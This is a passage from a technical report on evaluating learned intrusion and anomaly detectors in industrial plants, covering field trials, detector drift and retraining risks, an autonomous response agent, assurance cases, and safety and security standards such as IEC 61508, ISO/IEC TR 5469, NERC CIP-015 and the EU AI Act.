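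The quiet period is more surprising than it looks because of how the researchers set the threshold. If conditions stayed the same throughout the 75 days, the highest D was equally likely to occur on any of them, so it had a 20% chance of falling in the first 15. A threshold set exactly at the highest value from those 15 days would therefore have had an 80% chance of causing at least one false alarm. The small extra margin may have prevented alarms, the first 15 days may have been unusually varied, or the result may have been luck.

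The short training period may even have helped to keep PASAD from raising alarms. Readings from the part of the cycle missing from the training data would lie far from the centre of the cluster. If some of them occurred during the 15 days, they would have increased the threshold, allowing an attacker to manipulate the signal more without being detected.

Nobody staged an attack in the factory, so the trial gives no estimate of recall. Almgren and colleagues say that PASAD had detected subtle attacks in other datasets, but those tests used different signals and thresholds. They wanted to find out whether such a system could run unattended on cheap hardware, and it did. The trial was in effect a period of silent operation, in which a detector runs on live data while nobody acts on its alerts.

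### The same tank and valve five years later

A trial of 75 days is also too short to reveal how a plant ages. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, describe lessons from what they call an operational plant, but their plant examples come from the SWaT testbed. They say they want detectors that work in city-scale systems, and mention a treatment works that produces 100 million gallons a day, nearly 14,000 times SWaT's output. They don't say how long their detectors ran. The examples are still useful because they compare the same equipment in 2015 and 2020.

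The AICrit detector learns how a plant's components affect one another from the plant's design drawings and recorded data. Its training data came from 2015. It raised false alarms when its developers ran it during a 2020 attack contest at iTrust.

The water level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm in the 2015 data. In 2020 the plant kept it between 250 and 1,000 mm, which was harmless. The simple detector MinMax would also have raised a false alarm, because the 2015 range gives it a lower limit of 700 mm.

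The other false alarms came from the valve that fills the raw-water tank. In 2015 the valve took seven to nine seconds to open or close fully. Five years later it took 12 to 15 seconds, so the flow no longer changed when AICrit predicted it would.

Noise also caused problems, because lost packets, transmission delays and human error can all leave wrong values in the plant's data store. Raman and colleagues therefore discard packets with invalid contents and raise an alert only when a discrepancy lasts longer than a set time. This time limit filters out brief glitches, but it also delays every real alert and misses any shorter manipulation.

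Even in SWaT, a small plant, six neural networks that each monitored one stage detected attacks better than a single network monitoring all six. The researchers attribute this to sensors within a stage being more closely related. A city plant would need many more such models, each with its own threshold and false alarms.

They also report that between 35% and 64% of the alerts from four common one-class methods on SWaT were false. If attacks made up the usual 12% of the test samples, only about one in 640 alerts from the best of the four would be correct at a plant with one hour of attacks a year.

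### Are plants as regular as researchers assume?

The case for anomaly detection in plants assumes that plants behave regularly. *Questioning the Myth* (Schuster and König, 2024) examines how uniform industrial network traffic is, and Lenz and colleagues cite it as a sign that industrial systems may be less deterministic than researchers often assume. Recordings from working sites suggest that how regular a plant appears depends on the site and on what the detector measures.

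In *From Power to Water*, Ortiz, Rosso and colleagues compared network traffic from three working utilities: a power grid that serves about 40 million people in the Americas, a gas distributor in a European metropolitan area, and a wastewater plant that serves about 650,000 people in an American city.

| | Power grid | Gas network | Wastewater plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of recording | 8 hours | 85 days | 24.5 hours |
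| Protocol | IEC 104 | IEC 104 | Modbus |
| When field devices send data | mostly when a value changes | when the control centre asks, mostly every 1 or 10 minutes | when the control server asks, every second for 43% of devices |

The power grid and the gas network use the same protocol differently. A power grid has to balance supply and demand constantly, so its devices report changes as they happen, and the gaps between messages follow no fixed pattern. In the gas network, each station controls itself, and the control centre needs only occasional updates. A detector that learns message timing would find a regular schedule in the gas network's traffic but not in the grid's.

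Traffic can also be regular in ways other than timing. About 97% of the grid's data messages belong to two types, both carrying measurements, so a detector that checks message types would be working with very uniform traffic. The wastewater plant, by contrast, has strict timing but the most varied packet sizes of the three.

Commands that change something are rare at all three sites, but still too common to justify an alert each time. The most common write command in the wastewater plant makes up 0.34% of its Modbus messages. With 71 million packets in about a day, the plant probably had many thousands of legitimate commands.

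The long gas recording also includes a period of network maintenance, when field devices switched to a different control server. Gas operators sometimes opened or closed valves by hand during local maintenance. One ordinary week of training data for a one-class detector might include neither. The recordings of eight hours of grid traffic and one day at the wastewater plant are too short to show how often such exceptions occur.

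Imitation traffic may not show this variety. Ortiz and colleagues note that datasets made to resemble power grids tend to have simple, regular patterns. Lin and Nadjm-Tehrani (2020) point out in *A Comparative Analysis of Emulated and Real IEC-104 Spontaneous Traffic* that designers base such traffic on their own assumptions about how control systems behave.

### One hour against the next in a coal-fired power station

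Another way to measure regularity is to count how much of one hour's traffic exactly repeats the hour before. Schuster and König (2024), in *No Need for Details*, recorded two consecutive hours at three points in a working coal-fired power station in January 2023. One was at the network boundary between the site and the outside world, another was where data for the control room was combined, and the last was in the system that controlled steam production for a turbine. The table gives the share of samples in the second hour that had not occurred in the first.

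| | Single packets | Sequences of three packets | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary network | 63% | 75% | 36% |
| Plant control | 27% | 88% | 71% |
| Steam production | 4% | 30% | 75% |

In the steam network, 96% of packets were repeats, which supports the usual assumption for detectors that examine packets one by one. But three-quarters of the connections were new. The description of a connection includes its duration and the gaps between its packets in milliseconds, so even a tiny delay makes it count as new.

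The order of packets in the plant control network also varied. If the new packets had been scattered at random, about 61% of three-packet sequences would have contained at least one. But 88% of the sequences were new, which suggests that many familiar packets also arrived in unfamiliar combinations.

A good one-class detector should accept a new packet that is not suspicious, such as one that differs from earlier packets only by one digit in a sensor reading. Schuster and König conclude that industrial traffic is more regular than office traffic but still too varied to describe with fixed rules, and they use this to argue for machine learning.

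The study tested four learning methods and merged alarms that repeated within 30 seconds. The best detectors raised between zero and two false alarms an hour in the plant control and steam networks. In the boundary network, the best detector working on single packets raised 11 an hour. Two an hour is 48 a day, and a detector that raised none in an hour could still average as many as 72 a day.

These figures are also optimistic because of how the researchers chose the detectors. They tried up to 1,000 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one that did best on both hours. The recordings contain no attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have had a perfect score. To check that the chosen detectors could detect attacks, the researchers ran them on public testbed data that included some. For each of the three networks, there was at least one detector whose average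 of recall and the share of normal samples accepted was above 90% on at least one testbed, so at least some of the detectors could detect attacks.

Process data from working plants is harder to find. Almgren and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hadžiosmanović and colleagues that tested a detector on recorded rather than live data from real water purification plants. Schuster and König report from years of fieldwork that most sites lack the well-organised store of sensor readings that process detectors require. They also report that operators often cannot add one because it would breach the equipment supplier's warranty. They acknowledge that no public source confirms this.

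### How retraining can teach a detector to accept an attack

A detector has to be updated as its plant changes. Raman and colleagues recommend updating it regularly with new data, and automatically when recent data differ clearly from the old. Retraining on the 2020 readings would have stopped the false alarms about the tank. It would also have stopped the alarms about the slow valve, although maintenance staff would probably want to know that a valve was wearing out.

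An attacker can exploit such updates. Suppose the operator of the example tank runs MinMax with a margin of 10% of the normal range and retrains it every Sunday on the past week's data. The level normally stays between 500 and 800 mm, so the upper limit is 830 mm. An intruder raises the level at which the inlet valve closes, so the tank fills to just under 830 mm. MinMax raises no alarm. When the operator retrains it on Sunday, the normal range becomes 330 mm and the upper limit rises to 863 mm.

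If the intruder raises the level to just below the limit every week, the upper limit in week k is

upper limit = 500 + 300 × 1.1^k

This gives weekly limits of 830, 863, 899, 939, 983 and 1,031 mm, so in the sixth week the water can overflow a rim at 1,000 mm without an alert. With MinMax's original margin of half the range, the intruder would need only two weeks. Without retraining, the limit would have stayed at 830 mm and the detector would have raised an alert in the second week.

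A slowly worsening fault has the same effect without an attacker. Retraining only when the data change does not help, because the manipulation changes the data and so triggers the retraining. For a tank, an engineer can add a fixed limit below the rim that retraining cannot change, but many other signals have no such obvious boundary.

Weekly retraining would also have been risky at the smaller Polish heat plant, where intruders explored the network for eleven days before they stopped the turbine. At least one update would have fallen within those eleven days and added the intruders' traffic to the baseline for normal activity.

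### Telling a new product from a failing bearing

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues leave the final judgement to a person. They worked with a Polish steel factory to build their simulated rolling mill, using measurements from the real mill. The mill thins steel strip by pressing it between four pairs of rolls.

The simulated recording contains 10,000 samples, the first 8,000 of them from the mill's main product. The next four stretches of 500 samples cover, in order, a second product, the same product with a failing bearing at the second pair of rolls, and two further products. Four standard anomaly detectors trained on the main product flagged the harmless new products as well as the failure, so an operator could not have used their alerts to tell the failure from a change of product.

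The method first looks for a change in the data by comparing the latest motor currents and torques (the turning force on the rolls) with earlier ones and adding up the differences over time. When the total passes a threshold, it reports a change. It detected all four changes between 10 and 50 samples after they occurred.

The method then adapts a classifier to the new data in batches of 50 samples. The classifier labels each sample as normal or anomalous. At this stage, the method has not yet determined whether the new data come from a new product or a breakdown.

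Finally, it uses a technique called SHAP to calculate how much each sensor reading contributes to the classifier's decisions. SHAP compares the model's output with and without a given reading, across many combinations of the other readings. A positive value means the reading moved the decision towards "anomalous", and a negative value means the opposite. The operator sees these values plotted batch by batch, next to the raw signals.

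During the bearing failure, the typical contributions of current and torque at the second pair of rolls fell clearly below their values for the harmless products. An expert from the factory had named current and torque as the most important signs of bearing wear. The operator can combine these contributions with information missing from the classifier's data, such as a recent repair or a planned change of product, to decide whether to stop the mill.

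The experiment covers only one simulated failure. When the researchers tried to automate the last step, the software also reported changes at the third and fourth pairs of rolls, which were probably false positives. The classifier needs labelled examples of anomalies, which few plants have. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues also say that the method has difficulty locating gradual changes. A patient attacker would make changes gradually. The researchers did not test attacks, in which an intruder might falsify the current and torque readings.

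### What operators and suppliers report

Much of what is publicly known about operators' views comes from researchers who have worked with them. Schuster and König list the conditions set by operators of energy networks that run around the clock. A detector must monitor passively, with no changes to any computer or controller and almost none to the network. It must also work with whatever equipment and process the site has, learn without examples of attacks and adjust itself.

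These conditions rule out many published detectors, including all supervised ones.

At the Swedish paper factory, Almgren and colleagues found that few people could set up a recording of network traffic from the process. The OT technicians knew the process but not how to capture traffic, while the IT technicians had limited access to the process. Choosing one useful register out of 1,300 also took advice from someone at the factory, even though PASAD is supposed to need no knowledge of the plant.

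The factory did not allow the researchers to connect to their device remotely, so the device saved its data to a USB drive and staff sent them a copy from time to time. The researchers found it easier to bring a detector into a plant than to get data out of the plant. Staff also did not want another system to look after, so the device restarted itself whenever it received no readings for 30 minutes.

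Raman and colleagues point out that most detectors' alerts don't show an operator where the problem is, or whether an attack or a broken part caused it. Someone who knows both the process and the network therefore has to investigate the alert, and such people are scarce.

Suppliers emphasise a different problem: many plants record too little to investigate an incident. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that after an incident, too many organisations cannot determine what happened. Some rely on IT monitoring that does not cover the plant, and others have hardly invested in monitoring. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells industrial monitoring, but Schuster and König also say that the networks they know have firewalls at best and no security monitoring inside.

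Lee also reports, from Dragos's own data, that organisations with comprehensive monitoring of their OT contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring may well explain part of the difference, but organisations that pay for it probably also have more security staff, better backups and rehearsed plans, all of which would shorten an incident. The figures don't separate learned detectors from simpler tools such as traffic logs, and they don't cover false alarms.

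These accounts give plausible reasons a plant might not buy or keep a detector, but none is an independent survey of operators, so they do not show how common each reason is.

### Results that stay inside companies

The most informative records come from plants that have used a detector for years. They would show how many alerts the staff received, how many they investigated, and which attacks or faults they discovered some other way. Suppliers and their customers hold this information and have little reason to release it. A supplier gains nothing by reporting that a customer switched its product off after too many false alarms, and a plant that discloses what its detector missed may help attackers.

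Operators may also keep successes secret, because reporting that a detector caught an intruder early would reveal that someone got in. The missing results could therefore make detectors look better or worse than they are, though commercial interest probably favours publishing good news.

Even researchers with access can share only part of what they see. Confidentiality agreements prevent Schuster and König from publishing their recordings from the power station, so nobody else can test a detector on them or check the false-alarm counts. The sites that take part are also unlikely to be typical. The Swedish factory had a contact person who knew the process, could supply logs of every stoppage and was willing to have an experimental device on the network for 75 days.

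## What safety and security standards ask of a learned detector

When PASAD ran in the Swedish paper factory, its alarms could not stop the production line. A plant needs far less evidence to try a detector that only raises alarms than to use one that can close a valve.

An advisory detector alerts a person, who decides what to do. If it misses an attack, the plant is no worse off than it would be without the detector, and a false alarm takes up somebody's time. Some detectors instead rank the alarms that other systems raise, so that staff see the most urgent ones first. Staff may never read an alarm at the bottom of a list of 200, so a ranking error can hide an attack they would otherwise have noticed, even though ranking looks like advice. An acting detector changes the plant, for instance by blocking a command or restarting a controller, and its false alarms interrupt the process before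 anyone has checked them.

### An agent that restarts live processes

Le and Stadler (2026) point out in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* that security guidelines for OT mostly leave the response to intrusions to human operators. They trained an agent that responds on its own and tested it on a software replica of a small plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network, finds and scans the supervisory computers, breaks into one, learns from it how the PLCs work, and then tampers with a tank.

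The agent cannot observe any of these steps directly. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each supervisory computer's traffic with the office, and one for each PLC's traffic with the supervisory computers. It then chooses one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and gives it new credentials and a new address, which shuts out the intruder but may interrupt the process.

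Le and Stadler expressed the agent's goal as a cost for every 30-second period, which the agent learns to keep low.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tank under the attacker's control | 10 per period |
| Computer scanned, broken into, or used to study the PLCs | 0.2, 1.5 or 3.5 per period |
| Reset of one computer | 2 |
| Reset of one tank process | 3 |

These numbers determine how readily the agent interrupts the plant. If a reset would prevent only one more period of tampering, it is worthwhile once the probability of tampering exceeds 30%, because 0.3 × 10 equals the reset penalty of 3. If the tampering would otherwise last longer, a reset is justified at a lower probability. A plant where a restart spoils a day's production would need a much higher reset penalty, and the agent would have to learn a different strategy.

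The researchers attacked the replica for 40,000 periods, or about 14 days, to measure how the packet counts depend on what the attacker is doing. Measuring how they depend on the full state of the plant would have taken about 100 million periods. They then trained the agent by trial and error in a faster simulator. The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the intruder has progressed and updates them every period. If the attacker controls a tank in 200 of the 500 guesses, the agent treats the probability that the attacker controls that tank as 40%.

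Le and Stadler tested the agent on the replica against an attacker that takes the shortest path to a tank, one that explores first, and one that avoids recently reset machines. Against all three, the best version's total penalty was close to that of an agent with full information about the attacker's actions. Two versions that worked directly from recent packet counts did worse. The best version's penalties were higher on the replica than in the simulator, which the researchers had expected because the simulator is only an approximation.

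The test provides little evidence about false alarms. Every run lasted 100 periods, or 50 minutes, and included an attacker, whereas a real plant might go years without one. Total cost also combines tampering and resets in one number, so it does not show how often the agent reset a healthy tank. An agent that did so in one period out of 1,000 would interrupt a plant that is not under attack about three times a day.

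Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, identifies another weakness. The agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, so its best results depend on having that model. Le and Stadler did not test whether the agent works on other systems or against other attacks. They also placed no safety limits on its actions, though they plan to include some when they evaluate the approach on an industrial testbed. Pogorelec suggests an advisory use that needs no learned response, in which staff could see the probability that an intruder has broken into each computer and handle the resets themselves.

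### An assurance case for an overflow detector

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety engineers call it a safety case, and several industries, including nuclear power and air traffic control, require one. Engineers often draw it as a diagram that splits the main claim into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one.

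A short case for a detector that guards the example tank against overflow might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In at least 90% of attacks that would make the tank overflow, the detector alerts the operator within two minutes. It raises at most one false alarm a week. |
| Operating conditions | The inflow is at most 2.5 cubic metres an hour, and the rim is at 1,000 mm. An operator is always on duty and can close a hand valve within five minutes. The existing high-level switch stays in service. |
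| Argument | Water can rise only if more flows in than out. If the level reading is true, it will pass 800 mm and show the problem. If the reading is false, it will disagree with the flow meters. |
| Evidence | The detector caught 30 out of 30 staged attacks on this tank within two minutes. It ran for 21 days without a false alarm. Operators reached the valve within five minutes in timed drills. |
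| Assumption most likely to fail | The flow meters tell the truth. |

The two-minute limit comes from the worst case. If an attack begins when the tank is at 800 mm, just as the valve should close, the water has 200 mm left to rise. At 28 mm a minute it reaches the rim in about seven minutes, and the operator needs five of them. An alert after six minutes would count as a detection in most published scores but would come too late to prevent an overflow.

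Writing down the argument also exposes its weak point, which is that the level and flow readings pass through the same PLC. An intruder who can falsify one reading can probably falsify the others, and could make them all consistent with a tank that is not filling. The 30 staged attacks would not reveal this problem if the testers changed only the level reading. The plant could wire one flow meter to a separate recorder, or limit the claim to attacks that leave the flow readings intact.

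The evidence also applies only while the plant's equipment and settings stay the same. A stronger inlet pump would shorten the seven minutes, and a higher setpoint would leave less room below the rim. Either change would invalidate the case, even if the detector worked exactly as before.

### What AMLAS adds

Ordinary software has a written specification, and a safety engineer can check the code against it. A learned detector has training data instead. The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to fill this gap, and Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version. It divides the work into six stages, each of which contributes part of the safety case:

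1. Define the component's task, its surroundings and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Translate these into requirements that a machine-learning model can be tested against.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data that it did not see in training.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the working system.

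The process is iterative, so a failure in verification may send the developers back to collect more data.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the method with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The car must detect a sign correctly in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it. In each frame, the probability of reporting a sign that is not there must stay below 1%. They treat false detections as a hazard because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind.

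The same limit would be useless for a tank, because a detector that raised a false alert in 1% of seconds would produce 864 a day. Paterson and colleagues derived their figures from the speed, brakes and surroundings of a car. A plant would have to derive its own from how long the tank takes to overflow and how many alarms its staff can handle.

Detector papers most often skip the step of translating the requirements into something a model can be tested on. An operator can understand a requirement such as "alert within two minutes of the start of an attack". A target such as "F1 of at least 0.95" is easy to test, but a detector could meet it and still alert too late. AMLAS requires developers to justify the link between the original requirement and the test target. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues combine missed signs, false signs and position errors in one score with a minimum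 of 0.90. They add that developers must show that a model reaching this minimum also meets each original requirement.

AMLAS also requires data to be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete. SWaT data would be weak support for a detector in another plant under the relevance criterion, and few plants have recorded enough attacks to balance the classes.

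Two features of AMLAS limit its use for intrusion detection. It focuses mainly on supervised learning completed before the system goes into service, so it is poorly suited to a one-class detector that retrains every week. Its robustness requirements cover variations that experts can list in advance, such as rain, fog or damage to a sign, but not the unlisted variations an attacker looks for.

### How IEC 61508 measures protection on demand

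IEC 61508 is the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable equipment, and its current edition dates from 2010. It covers functions that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong, such as a switch that closes the inlet valve when the water reaches 950 mm. Each time the switch has to work is called a demand. If demands occur no more than once a year, the standard rates the function by its average probability of failure on demand.

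Engineers work out the target from the harm they want to prevent. Suppose the normal level control fails once every five years, and the plant can accept an overflow once in 200 years. Then

required failure probability = (1/200) / (1/5) = 0.025

The switch may fail on at most one demand in 40. If it jams once in 40 years on average and staff test it every year, a jam lasts six months on average before they find it. The probability that the switch fails on demand is therefore about 1/40 × 1/2, or 0.0125, which is below the limit of 0.025.

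IEC 61508 groups such probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). To prove a level by testing alone, a plant would need a long run of demands without a failure. The last column gives the number of failure-free demands needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below the upper end of the range, calculated by the same method as the confidence bounds on recall.

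| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

A detector needs 29 tests without a miss to meet the figure for SIL 1, so one that caught all 36 attacks in SWaT would pass. With one miss, it would need 46 tests, more than SWaT contains. SIL 2 would take about eight times as many attacks as the dataset has. The tests must also represent the demands the detector will face. Only some of the 36 attacks were meant to make a tank overflow, and all took place in one laboratory.

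If staff have to act on the detector's alerts, each demand tests their response as well as the model. Suppose the detector catches 95% of attacks in time and the operator closes the valve in time after 90% of those alerts. Together they prevent 85.5% of overflows and fail on 14.5% of demands, which is too many even for SIL 1.

Numbers of this kind suit parts that wear out, because failures such as a jammed switch occur at random and at a measurable rate. A trained detector with fixed weights does not wear out, and if it misses an attack, it will miss the same attack every time. IEC 61508 addresses such built-in errors mainly by setting requirements for how developers specify, write and check software, and many of these requirements presuppose a written specification.

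Deliberate attacks make this calculation even less reliable. Multiplying the rate of demands by the probability of failure gives the rate of overflows only if the switch is no more likely to be broken during a demand than at any other time. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary faults, and in the example, one demand every five years and a failure probability of 0.0125 give one overflow in 400 years. But an intruder can disable the switch and then create the demand. If an intruder succeeds at this once in 50 years, attacks cause eight times as many overflows as faults do, and a more reliable switch would not prevent them. The Triton intruders targeted this kind of protection when they put malware in the refinery's safety controllers.

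Passing tests on 29 staged attacks is useful evidence that a detector will catch similar attacks, but it does not give the probability that the detector will fail against intruders who study it and choose attacks it misses.

### Functional safety standards for AI

Until recently, functional safety standards hardly mentioned AI, and some forbade it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is the first document in the IEC 61508 tradition devoted to AI. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements for plants to meet. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

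Its main contribution is a classification by use. The right-hand column applies it to the tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | makes automatic decisions within a safety system | a detector serves as the overflow protection and closes the valve |
| A2 | works within a safety system but makes no automatic decisions | a model checks the high-level switch for faults |
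| B1, B2 | helps only to develop a safety system | a model helps engineers choose the switch's trip point |
| C | lies outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | a detector's alerts lead staff to stop the inflow |
| D | cannot affect the safety function, because the plant has separated the two | a detector reads copied traffic and alerts the security team |

An agent like Le and Stadler's could still cause harm even if engineers left it out of the safety system. As an example of level C, TR 5469 gives an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Restarting a tank process could have that effect if a valve stayed open during the restart.

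TR 5469 also sorts the technology by how far engineers can check it. Class I technology fits existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for class III. MinMax comes close to class I, because an engineer can read its two limits for each signal and compare them with the height of the tank. Deep neural networks more often belong in class II or III. Levels A1 to C allow only models that finish learning during development, so a detector that keeps learning in service would need the separation of level D.

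Engineers could use TR 5469 to assess whether an anomaly detector might endanger the process, but it offers little help in judging whether the detector stops intruders. The document covers safety when the AI model itself is attacked, for example with inputs designed to mislead it, and explicitly excludes how to control malicious action arising from a cybersecurity threat.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, it covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Engineers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft in spring 2026. Comments on that draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial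 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April.

### What security rules require of monitoring

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-3, from 2013, requires a control system to support continuous monitoring that detects and reports security breaches in good time. The requirement applies from the second of four security levels upward. It sets no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate, and a plant can meet it without machine learning. Another rule in Part 3-3 matters more for detectors that act on what they find. Security measures must not harm essential functions, such as control of the process and the operator's view of it, unless a risk assessment supports this. The series is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding.

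North America's electricity industry has binding rules on network monitoring. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *Cyber Security* standard CIP-015-1 applies to the grid's more important control systems. A company must collect data on network activity and have methods to detect anomalies, evaluate them and decide what to do. It must also keep the relevant data and protect them from tampering, which is sensible because intruders destroyed logs in Poland.

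CIP-015-1 sets no required rate for detection or false alarms. Companies can prove compliance through documents such as configuration settings, records of detected events, and a description of normal communication. A company could produce all of these for a detector that missed most attacks. Companies must evaluate anomalies, so every alert creates work, which might even encourage them to set a high alert threshold. The standard covers only network data, so it does not apply to process detectors like MinMax.

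FERC approved CIP-015-1 on 26 June 2025 and, according to NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*, ordered NERC to extend it to systems that control access to the protected networks and buildings. FERC approved the extended version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), control centres must comply with the first version from 1 October 2028, and the second replaces it a year later, applying in stages until 1 October 2031. Dragos, which sells monitoring products, reports that only 46% of the OT environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring, so for many companies the first step will be to start recording the traffic.

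Official guidance on AI in OT is more specific about risks but has no legal force. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with a disclaimer that all action under it is voluntary. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and to define thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also recommend that owners first check whether an established technology would meet their needs. This is useful advice because simple limit checks match neural networks on some testbeds.

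The agencies also advise that owners should know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, which is Axelsson's argument. They warn that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. They set no acceptable false-alarm rate, although a fictional example in the guidance requires false alarms to be rare. They advise owners to test on non-production systems before moving to the plant.

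CISA and its partners refer owners to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for general guidance on managing the risks. The framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to every sector. It describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage AI risks but prescribes no tests for intrusion detectors. NIST's guide to OT security, last revised in September 2023, is also voluntary and recommends monitoring.

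The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems may not apply to intrusion detectors. AI counts as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Recital 55 excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from safety components, though recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and do not themselves create rights or duties.

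Much therefore depends on the word "solely". A detector that searches network traffic for intruders fits the exception well. A process detector is harder to classify, because a falling level looks the same whether an intruder or a leaking pipe caused it, and a supplier may advertise the product for detecting both. Recital 55 lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components. A detector that shuts off a pump to protect the plant would be harder still to describe as purely a cybersecurity tool.

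The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Does an advisory detector need safety-grade proof?

The argument for requiring less proof of an advisory detector is that it only adds to existing protections. The high-level switch stays in service, staff continue their usual rounds, and if the detector misses an attack, the plant would have missed it anyway. TR 5469 supports this view by including in level C techniques that further reduce risk and whose failure is not critical. Requiring 299 staged attacks would exclude a detector that caught half of all intrusions and did no harm.

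This argument assumes that people behave as they did before the detector was installed. CISA and its partners warn that operators may come to rely on AI, miss problems that it fails to flag, and lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Suppose operators on their rounds notice 80% of attempts to tamper with the tank, and a new detector catches 70%. If the two are independent and the rounds stay as thorough as they were, together they catch 94% of attempts. If staff stop making rounds because they trust the detector, the figure falls to 70%, below the original 80%. To keep the combined rate at 80%, the rounds must still catch a third of attempts.

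False alarms can also do physical harm when people act on them. Closing the example tank's inlet valve for ten minutes is harmless, but stopping the heating in Lviv in sub-zero weather because of a false alarm would have left homes cold. The shutdowns that Triton set off kept a refinery idle for a total of 17 days. An advisory detector cannot trigger such a shutdown itself, but an operator with only a few minutes to decide may act on its alert without checking it.

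The two sides disagree more about whether the other protection stays in place than about detectors themselves. A plant can keep its high-level switch but delay replacing it, or leave a night shift unfilled, because the detector is there. From then on the detector is part of the protection, however its manual describes it, and the plant should have to show how often it fails on demand. Until a plant relies on the detector in this way, it seems reasonable not to require proof of a failure probability against attackers, which nobody can supply anyway.

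The exemption should not extend to false alarms, since staff respond to those whether or not the switch still works. Evidence about false alarms is also much easier to collect than evidence about attacks, because it doesn't require attacking the plant. Three weeks of silent operation without a false alarm would support a limit of one a week under the same conditions.

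## Tests before a plant relies on a detector

No standard sets a pass mark for a learned detector, so each plant has to write its own acceptance plan. Several groups have published recommendations that a plant can use, though most are meant for researchers or large companies. Together they suggest six steps: work out how soon an alert must come, fix a false-alarm budget, compare the detector with simpler ones, run it silently, attack it, and set rules for later changes.

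A hypothetical water plant has four operators and serves a town of 5,000 people. Treated water enters a storage tank through a motorised valve controlled by a PLC, then flows to the town. The plant is considering a one-class detector that reads the tank's level, inflow, outflow and other process data once a second. The detector would alert the operator on duty but could not control the plant.

### How soon an alert must come

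A plant should begin by identifying its critical assets and processes, according to PETRAS's *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems Deployment Guidelines for Industry*, a short guide from a British research centre. In the town plant, one of these is the storage tank. An intruder could hold the reported level low so that the PLC leaves the valve open. At night the open valve lets in 30 cubic metres an hour and the town uses only 10, an excess of 20. If the tank has 10 cubic metres of free space when the attack begins, then

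time to overflow = 10 / 20 = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes

In drills, the on-call operator took up to 20 minutes at night to drive to the plant and close a hand valve. The alert therefore has to come within 10 minutes. The same calculation gives very different deadlines for other harms.

| Harm | Time until it happens | Time staff need | Latest useful alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank overflows | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
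| Tank runs dry (100 cubic metres stored, 50 an hour flowing out) | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Too much chlorine reaches the nearest houses | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | none |

This step identifies detectors that find attacks too late, such as the rules that took an average of 30 hours to raise their first alert on BATADAL. It also identifies harms that no alert can prevent. If a chlorine overdose is one of them, the plant needs another protection against it, such as a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount.

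### Turning a false-alarm budget into a threshold

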